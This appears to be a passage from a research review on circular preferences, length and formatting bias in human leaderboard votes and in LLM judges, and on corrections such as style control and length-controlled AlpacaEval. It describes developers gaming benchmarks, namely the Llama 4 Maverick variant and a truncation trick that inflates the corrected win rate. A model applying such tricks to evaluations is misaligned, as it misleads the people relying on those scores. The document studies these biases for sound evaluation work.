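Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even if someone really does choose A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time, this doesn't prove that the person ever had circular preferences. They might have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it from time to time, perhaps caring more about the prize on one occasion and more about the chance of winning on another. This is Condorcet's paradox with one person's changing rankings in place of several voters.

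The idea can be tested because any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person uses some ranking on each occasion, the percentages of choices that agree with the three statements therefore add up to at most 200. Changing rankings cannot explain a cycle of three 73% majorities, which add up to 219, but they can explain majorities of 54%, 54% and 56%, which add up to 164.

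Regenwetter and colleagues applied such tests to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that much of the evidence for circular preferences was consistent with transitive preferences that vary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the circular choices of language models.

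Birnbaum objected in the same year that the test uses only overall percentages. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in one session, and the opposite in the next. The preferences are circular in both sessions, but every pair comes out at 50%, which looks like transitive indifference. Birnbaum recommended examining the pattern of choices within each session. Regenwetter and colleagues defended their test in a reply. More recent experiments have also produced circular choices. Okahara and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna, along with Tversky's, as evidence that human judgments are inconsistent.

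The dispute matters less for fitting scores to AI answers than for fixing the inconsistency. A person whose rankings are orderly but keep changing can break the cycle-sum condition as easily as someone with truly circular preferences. If the rankings change with the criterion, clearer instructions about what to judge might help. They would probably help less if the person cannot perceive small differences.

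The test also cannot detect the kind of cycle that a flat length bonus would cause. The majorities in such a cycle are narrow and well within what changing rankings can produce, so data on length could pass the test even if people did compare answers attribute by attribute.

### How sharply people discriminate

People also differ in how reliably they notice the same difference. In the tilted-bar data that Xing analysed, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 to 2.70 per step of true difference, depending on the participant. At a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

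Pooling such people can break the cycle-sum condition even when they all agree on which option is better. Suppose each of these two participants makes half of the choices, and A is one step better than B, which is one step better than C. Together they choose A over B 77% of the time, and B over C equally often, so the log-odds are 1.23 for each pair. If each option had a single score, the log-odds of choosing A over C would be the sum, 2.46. Instead they choose A over C 85% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.76. The cycle sum is therefore 0.70, but the majority still chooses the better option in every pair, so no cycle appears.

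People were also more likely to choose a bar the longer they looked at it. For a given true difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, compared with an average of 1.14 for one step in the true difference. Looking longer may sway the choice, or people may look longer at the option they are already inclined to choose, as annotators did when they went back to their favourite answer. If looking does sway the choice, a long answer might gain an advantage simply because it takes longer to read, though nobody has shown that the effect carries over from bars to text.

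Response times, which showed how much the bars differed, may also help with text if researchers measure time per word instead of total time. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed with each other took slightly longer, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Those who disagreed also went back and forth between the two answers more often. These signals might help identify close or difficult comparisons, but they are much weaker than in the task with the bars.

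### Cycles in one person's choices between AI answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether individual people choose in cycles between AI answers that differ in length. Two papers come closest. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's consistency by looking for cycles among three items, which avoids showing the same pair twice. In its example, an annotator judges two pairs of sentences by grammar and the third by fluency, but the annotator could easily judge the third by length instead. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often model judges, rather than people, choose in cycles between long answers.

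The lawyers' judgments, which Yang and colleagues have released, would allow a first look at circular preferences. Each lawyer compared all three pairs formed from the same three outputs, which gives 510 triples. But a simple count of circular triples would be hard to interpret. If every choice were an independent draw with a 67% chance of favouring the better output, about 22% of the triples, or 113, would be circular by chance alone. Lawyers with firm opinions would produce fewer. Okahara and colleagues also warn that the number of circular triples does not always rise with the distance from a transitive preference.

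A convincing test would need many repeated choices by the same person. Suppose the true cycle sum is 0.56, as it would be with the flat bonus estimated from the lawyers. One person would have to make about 150 choices on each of the three pairs for the expected cycle sum to be twice its standard error. At two minutes per comparison, that would take 15 hours. The researchers would also need many different sets of answers with the same pattern of lengths and quality, because people would soon remember their earlier choices. Pooling choices from several people would be quicker, but differences between those people could also produce a nonzero cycle sum.

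## What votes on public leaderboards show

Public leaderboards collect far more comparisons than any experiment. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started one of them, Arena, in 2023, and it had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025 (Caoui, 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*). The votes show that longer answers tend to win and roughly how large their advantage is. They are much weaker evidence of why longer answers win, because nobody assigns the lengths at random.

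Arena picks the two chatbots at random and hides their names until the visitor votes. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both bad". Of the English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 that Caoui studied, 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad".

Caoui describes the voters as disproportionately researchers, engineers and enthusiasts. About 21% of their prompts concern mathematics or code, a much larger share than among ChatGPT users.

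### How style control works

In August 2024, many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Arena and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group behind the leaderboard, tested whether style was the reason. The method, called style control, adds a few terms to the Bradley–Terry fit:

1. For each vote, count the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers.
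2. For each of these features, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum.
3. Normalise the results so that the features are on a comparable scale.
4. Fit the chatbots' scores and one coefficient per feature at the same time, using

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + length coefficient × length difference + similar terms for formatting

5. Rank the chatbots by their scores alone.

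Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Using the relative difference in length affects whether the length term can produce cycles. The relative difference equals the tanh of half the logarithm of the length ratio, so it levels off when one answer is many times longer than the other, instead of growing by a fixed amount per word. For answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the steps from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400 count as 0.33 each, but the step from 100 to 400 counts as 0.60 instead of 0.67. The term can therefore add to the cycle sum of three answers, though at ordinary lengths it adds very little.

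### What a length advantage is worth

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis on Arena votes with extra terms for emojis and for the tone of the answer, which a language model had classified. The coefficients for length and formatting were:

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, length only | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emojis and tone |
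|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | – | 0.056 | 0.014 |

A coefficient is the change in log-odds when the normalised difference rises by one unit. LMSYS does not define the normalisation exactly, but the usual method makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical difference. If LMSYS did this, the 2025 length coefficient means that when two chatbots are equally good, an answer that is longer by a typical amount wins about 56% of the time. Having more headers by a typical amount raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

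A chatbot that always had this advantage of six percentage points would gain about 41 Elo points. An example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, released with the leaderboard's code, has seven neighbouring models, from OpenAI's o3 down to Gemini 2.5 Flash, within 18 points of each other, so length could easily decide their order.

The advantage of a longer answer depends on how widely lengths vary. If the standard deviation of the relative difference in length were 0.3, an answer twice as long as the other would win 57% of the time. Length alone could not raise the win rate above 69%, because the relative difference cannot exceed 1.

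The ranks did change when LMSYS applied the controls:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models fell far, and the top two models kept their places. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place. In the 2025 analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. This agrees with Caoui's measurements, in which Claude models wrote comparatively short answers and models from xAI (the maker of Grok) and Google wrote the longest.

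Tone mattered much less than length in the 2025 fit. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Emojis had almost no effect.

### Style control becomes the default

LMSYS introduced style control as an alternative to the ordinary ranking. It had evidently become the default by August 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists an exception that month. Style affected votes differently on the leaderboard for chatbots that search the web, so Arena went back to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit there while it studied the difference. The default probably changed before July 2025, when the changelog begins.

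Arena's text leaderboard still applied style control by default in late 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on an independent tracking site. The page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the style-controlled ranking of 28 October 2026, with 1,528 points. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's rank depends on it.

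### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Votes on a second leaderboard showed a similar preference for length under different conditions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons made during ordinary conversations, in which a user sees the current chatbot's next answer beside another's, with the names hidden. Most of the prompts were conversational, and about 60% of users took part in three comparisons or fewer.

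An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The rest were presumably mostly ties. These are raw percentages, so they also reflect any difference in quality between chatbots that write long answers and those that write short ones.

Scale AI's leaderboard controls for the difference in token count, whereas Arena's controls for the relative difference. In Scale AI's model, 2,000 extra tokens have the same effect whether the shorter answer has 100 tokens or 8,000. Because each extra token has a fixed effect, length adds nothing to a cycle sum in this model, but it can in Arena's.

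Showdown also controls for formatting and for loading time, with these effects on rank:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Loading time controlled | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | All three controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
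| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place because its answers were long. o3 often returned plain text where its rivals used formatting, and it gained four places when the ranking accounted for formatting.

Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also says that some unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. One possible factor is that slower models sometimes give better answers. The "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason at length before they answer, beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time could remove some of this real advantage.

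### Voters who want different lengths

Both leaderboards use one length coefficient for all users. Caoui instead used a method from economics that allows taste for length to differ between users and the average taste to vary with the prompt. The analysis covers 85,257 Arena votes and accounts for other features such as tone, formatting and reading difficulty.

The estimated tastes vary widely. Length has an average coefficient of 0.69 and a standard deviation across users of 1.10. For two otherwise equal answers, one of them about 1,200 tokens longer, and leaving aside votes for "both bad", the estimates imply the following:

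| User's taste for length | Coefficient | Chance of choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.40 | 40% |
| Average | 0.69 | 67% |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.79 | 86% |

On a typical prompt, about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter answer. Length helped most in writing, casual conversation, practical advice and requests for information, and less in mathematics and coding.

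Pooling users like these breaks the cycle-sum condition. Suppose three chatbots differ only in length, each writing 1,200 tokens more than the one before. Across all users, each would beat the next shorter one with 64% of the votes, and the longest would beat the shortest with 69%. If each chatbot had a single score and the scores matched the 64% results, they would predict about 75% for the longest against the shortest. The cycle sum is about 0.3, but the preferences don't form a cycle, because the longer answer wins every pair.

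The size of these tastes is uncertain. When Caoui assumed that all users had the same taste, the length coefficient was only 0.09, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model represents differences between people. The full data also had only about 1.5 comparisons per user or session, too few to observe most people's tastes directly. Caoui also notes that the length coefficient partly reflects completeness and accuracy, so some of the variation may come from differences in how much detail people want.

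### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Developers can adapt a model to the tastes of Arena's voters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model, and advertised a high Arena score. The score belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta's launch announcement called this an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score was for the downloadable model.

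Arena responded that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its policies.

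Caoui's data include both versions. The experimental one wrote the longest and most upbeat answers of the Llama models in the study. Its estimated quality was still higher than the downloadable version's after Caoui adjusted for length, formatting and tone. Either the two models also differed in substance, or voters responded to an aspect of style that Caoui did not measure.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that every developer could test variants, and that picking the luckiest of 50 would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. New votes correct for luck, but if a variant won because its answers were longer, new voters with the same taste would favour it too.

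### Cycles in Arena votes

To find out whether Arena votes contain inconsistencies of any kind, Xing tested whether a single score per chatbot could explain them.

Xing started with 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, removed the ties (31% of the votes), and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Xing then split the log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part, as in the earlier examples with three answers.

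The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the pattern, measured by squared log-odds. To estimate how large a cyclic part chance alone would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these sets and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). A standard test of the model's fit gave almost the same result.

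The votes fit a single ranking closely but not exactly. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for chance. For scale, the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit. By Xing's formula, the corrected loss corresponds to a typical gap of about two percentage points between actual win rates and those the scores predict. A typical length advantage has a larger effect, at six points.

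The evidence is also somewhat fragile. The result held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and it was no longer significant when pairs with fewer votes were included. Xing argues that ties mostly add uninformative votes, which dilute the pattern. No single loop of three models stood out, and the evidence comes from a small excess spread over the whole network.

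The test does not involve length. Xing stresses that each result combines many prompts and many voters, and that this alone can produce a cyclic part. For example, one model might win on code and another on poetry, and voters might have compared some pairs more often on one kind of prompt. Voters could also have paid more attention to some comparisons than to others, which is the explanation in Xing's theory.

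Differences in voters' taste for length may also contribute, but probably only a little, based on Caoui's estimates. If three chatbots' responses differed in length by steps of 1,200 tokens, these differences in taste would produce a cycle sum of about 0.3, comparable to the misfit Xing found. With steps of 360 tokens, the cycle sum would be only about 0.03. Length could therefore be the main cause only if many of the 32 models differed in average length by about a thousand tokens, or if voters responded to length in some other uneven way. A more direct test would be to add a length term to Xing's analysis and see whether the cyclic part shrinks.

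Whatever its cause, the misfit makes the scores depend partly on which pairs users happened to see. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to over-represented comparisons. This makes the scores less dependent on how often each model appeared but does not remove the cyclic part.

### Does style control remove quality along with bias?

The main objection to style control is that it may also penalise chatbots for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility and gives the example of a question that requires reasoning, where an answer that explains its steps is longer and more likely to be right.

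The objection is weaker than it appears, because the fit gives each chatbot its own score. If a chatbot is both better and wordier than its rivals, the score can absorb the difference in quality. The length coefficient comes from variation within pairs, that is, from whether a chatbot does better against the same rival on prompts where its answer is relatively longer. As Caoui notes, the estimate goes wrong only if answers that are unusually long for a given chatbot and prompt are also unusually good or bad.

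Correcting for length quite likely also removes credit for useful content, however. Suppose voters care only about content, and each standard deviation of extra length adds useful material that raises an answer's score by 0.24. The fit will then give length a coefficient of 0.24, even though no voter cares about length. If a thorough chatbot always writes one standard deviation more than its rival and deserves a lead of 0.50, the correction will reduce its lead to 0.26. On the Elo scale, its lead falls from 87 points to 45, although it deserved all 87.

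The length coefficient can also be too small, in which case the corrected ranking will still reward padding. This will happen if chatbots ramble when they can't answer a question, because their longest answers will then tend to be their worst.

The coefficient for lists was 0.031 when the fit included length and 0.111 when it didn't. Longer answers contain more lists, so without length in the fit, the list coefficient included some of the effect of length. The fit leaves out accuracy and completeness, so the length coefficient may also include some of their effects.

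If voters value length more in travel advice than in answers to coding questions, a single coefficient for all prompts will also correct too little for length in the travel advice and too much in the coding answers. Arena's decision to treat its search leaderboard separately suggests that such differences can be large enough to matter.

This objection does not apply to some controls. In May 2026 Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left in a new kind of comparison that begins in the middle of a conversation, and it added a term for position to the fit. If the software decides at random which chatbot appears on the left, position is unrelated to quality, so removing its effect loses no information about quality. Length may be related to quality, because it is part of how the chatbot responds to the prompt.

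Arena could randomise the length it asks for, much as it randomises the position of answers, by asking the same chatbot for a short or a long answer at random and comparing how often each wins. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, but Chen and colleagues still described their 2025 analysis as observational. Such a trial would show whether asking for more text wins votes. To show whether voters preferred the extra words or the extra content, some of the longer answers would have to give the same information as the short ones in more words, as in the study of picture descriptions.

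## Tests of language models used as judges

Collecting votes from people is too slow and expensive to repeat every time a developer changes a model, so developers often ask another language model to choose between two answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), one comparison cost about 0.1 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers use these judges to run benchmarks and to label training data in place of human annotators, so a judge's preference for length can affect which chatbot ranks first and what later models learn in training.

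Model judges are easier to test than people because they don't get tired or remember their earlier choices. Researchers can repeat a comparison with the order of the answers swapped, or with one answer padded, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once with the answers in each order, and either average the results or record a tie when the verdicts differ.

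*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models as judges on pairs of school reading texts and pairs of student essays, showing each pair in both orders. Five of the judges changed their verdict on 16% to 27% of pairs when the order changed, and the sixth, Gemma 3 4B, did so on most pairs. Most changes occurred in close pairs. With the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 34% of the closest quarter of pairs but only 4% of the most distant quarter. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini's two verdicts conflicted, it had nearly always picked the text shown first in the reading task and the essay shown second in the essay task.

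Soumik found almost no position bias in five other judges, but the test was easier because the two answers were identical and the judges could call a tie.

Position bias can produce a cycle even when length has no effect. Suppose answers A, B, and C are close in quality, and a judge picks the first answer in every close pair. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it sees each pair in both orders, every pair is a tie and the cycle disappears.

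### Cycles in the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three chatbots in pairs, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave.

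They measured intransitivity in two ways. The first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three preferences are inconsistent. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and inconsistencies include A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. The second measure is how far each win rate is from the one the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the other two. Like the cycle sum, it can detect a misfit even when there is no cycle.

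The first measure depends heavily on whether near-even results count as ties:

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One far ahead, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
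| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Cycles account for very little of GPT-3.5-Turbo's high figures. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders turned many of these preferences into near-ties, and a mix of ties and wins easily violates transitivity. On the second measure, where zero means a perfect fit, GPT-3.5-Turbo was still less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo, at about 0.26 compared with 0.11 to 0.14.

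The order of the responses also affected GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. When all three chatbots were close, its preferences were the same in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of these showed an inconsistency, compared with 67 of the other 588. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced its inconsistencies by 17% to 44%.

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, because a judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. A single inconsistent instruction out of 217 is weak evidence for this. Their test of prompts that asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing suggests it more strongly. With these prompts, the model's preferences agreed across answer orders on more instructions (301 instead of 217), but the number of inconsistent instructions rose from 68 to 153.

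### Newer judges

Later studies also differ in what they count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models from 2024 using the UltraFeedback dataset, and counted every case in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter model.

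In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found inconsistencies in 15.2% of sets of answers when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. Each set contained at least four answers, so it had more chances to contain an inconsistency than a set of three. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties, which the researchers recorded whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the two answers. When they instead added the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and took the most probable outcome, the rate fell to 4.4%.

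*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) counts only true cycles. Four judges released in 2024 and 2025 compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When they judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, whereas random choices would give 25%. Gupta and Kumar emphasise that a third to a half of the articles had at least one cycle. This is less serious than it sounds, because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% gives nearly one cycle for every two articles. The worst case is more worrying, with 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples circular for one article.

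Brocai and Becker's judges, the newest of these, had cycle rates that rounded to 0.0% in both tasks. Nearly all their inconsistencies were cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

| Study | Judges | True cycles | All inconsistencies, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.2–2.9% | 4.0–8.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.2–2.0% | 20.9–22.9% |
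| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | – | 7.6–10.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | 0.8–4.1% | – |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 3.6–29.3% |

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the preferences of language models as "frequently intransitive". That is fair if ties count as intransitivity, but true cycles are rare. The tied cases may not be mistakes, because a judge that can't detect a small difference in quality but can detect one twice as large will produce them, much as Tversky's employer ignored small differences in test scores.

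### Whether inconsistent judges rank badly

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the difference between the two texts' scores. Reversing a verdict between two nearly equal texts therefore changes little, and such reversals tend to average out. Mistakes about very unequal texts distort the ranking much more, but they are rare and hardly affect the overall consistency rate.

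The results mostly support this. Across twelve combinations of judge and task, the rate of inconsistent triples had a correlation of −0.61 with how closely the judge's ranking matched the human one. This correlation was not statistically significant, but twelve points can only reveal a strong relationship. Consistency on the most distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the same measure of accuracy. In the reading task, 27% of Gemma 3 4B's triples were inconsistent, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings were about equally accurate.

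On this view, a judge that uses length only to settle close pairs is much better than one that gets close pairs right and distant ones wrong. That seems correct when the texts vary widely in quality. But reversals caused by length don't average out, because they always favour the longer text. If two chatbots are equally good and one always writes more, it could win most of their close comparisons. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares the best models.

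Consistency is also no protection against length bias. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

### Rankings of whole chatbots

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 chatbots with each other and averaged the results over all instructions. When it judged each pair in both orders, they found no cycle among the chatbots. When it judged each pair only once, in a random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

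The win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The cycle sum is about 0.19.

Many benchmarks compare every chatbot with a single baseline, so inconsistency of this kind can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave the same position to 61% of the chatbots.

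The ranking of two chatbots can depend on the baseline even when the judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose the judge scores answers consistently, and chatbot X always gives average answers, while Y gives answers 4 points better on half the instructions and 4 points worse on the rest. Against a baseline 2 points below average, X wins 88% of the time and Y 56%. Against a baseline 2 points above average, X wins 12% of the time and Y 44%, so Y now ranks higher.

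A round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other, removes the dependence on one baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the tournament results and compared the ranking with Arena's. With both methods corrected for length, the rank correlation was 96.4% for the tournament and 95.0% for the single baseline. The Kendall correlation, which reflects how many pairs of chatbots are in the same order in both rankings, was 86.3% for the tournament and 82.1% for the single baseline. Matching each new chatbot with only a few others of similar strength required fewer comparisons and worked almost as well.

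Correcting for length made a much larger difference than the tournament did. It raised the rank correlation of the single-baseline method from 81.4% to 95.0%. Part of this gain was to be expected, because Xu and colleagues used Arena's style-controlled ranking, which already corrects for length.

### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval compares a chatbot's answers to its 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the average probability is the chatbot's win rate.

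AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but at first did not adjust for length, because people had shown similar preferences in their data. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64%.

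Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the chatbot wins = difference in model scores + length coefficient × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + a term for how hard the instruction is for the baseline

The difficulty term allows for a baseline that is, for example, better at coding than at other tasks. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all instructions, with the length difference set to zero.

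For example, suppose the regression predicts a 62% chance of winning, or log-odds of 0.49, on an instruction where the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 0.65. Length accounts for 0.65 × tanh(1), which is also about 0.49, so the predicted chance at equal lengths is 50%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game with prompts:

| Model | Win rate | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
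|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Uncorrected | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Before the correction for length, Claude 2.1 could easily overtake the standard version of GPT-4 just by writing more. After the correction, writing more only let it match GPT-4. Concise answers still did worse than standard ones, which may be fair if they left out useful information.

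Removing the effect of length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The increase is surprising because Arena's voters also favour longer answers, and Arena did not yet correct for style at the time. A likely reason is that some developers had optimised their models for AlpacaEval, whose judge favoured length more than people did. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. One such model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20.

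Unlike Arena's style control, the regression estimates a separate length coefficient for each chatbot, which a developer could exploit. The developer could cut every answer to a few characters except those that are much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the chatbot would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A mild penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate only to 12.2%.

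### Length and information

Like Arena's style control, the length-controlled win rate can penalise a chatbot whose extra words are useful. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that model judges favour long answers mostly because of the information in them. They divide an answer's quality, as the judge sees it, into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is high when the text is hard to predict from the instruction.

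To test desirability, the researchers kept the information mass about the same and changed other qualities of GPT-4's answers. Answers repeated three times were much longer but contained no added information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. In a second test, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without deliberately changing anything else. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat the concise ones.

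These experiments show that GPT-4 does not reward length regardless of content, but it might still reward padding that is less obvious than repeating a text three times. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since an irrelevant or false detail can be just as hard to predict as a helpful one.

Hu and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. The answers may really have been better, but a benchmark for comparing models should not depend this much on one instruction. They therefore built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This method needs no regression, but it requires baseline answers of many different lengths.

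### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik tested padding more directly, with five judges released between 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A similar score measures the preference for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) over plain prose with the same content:

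| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

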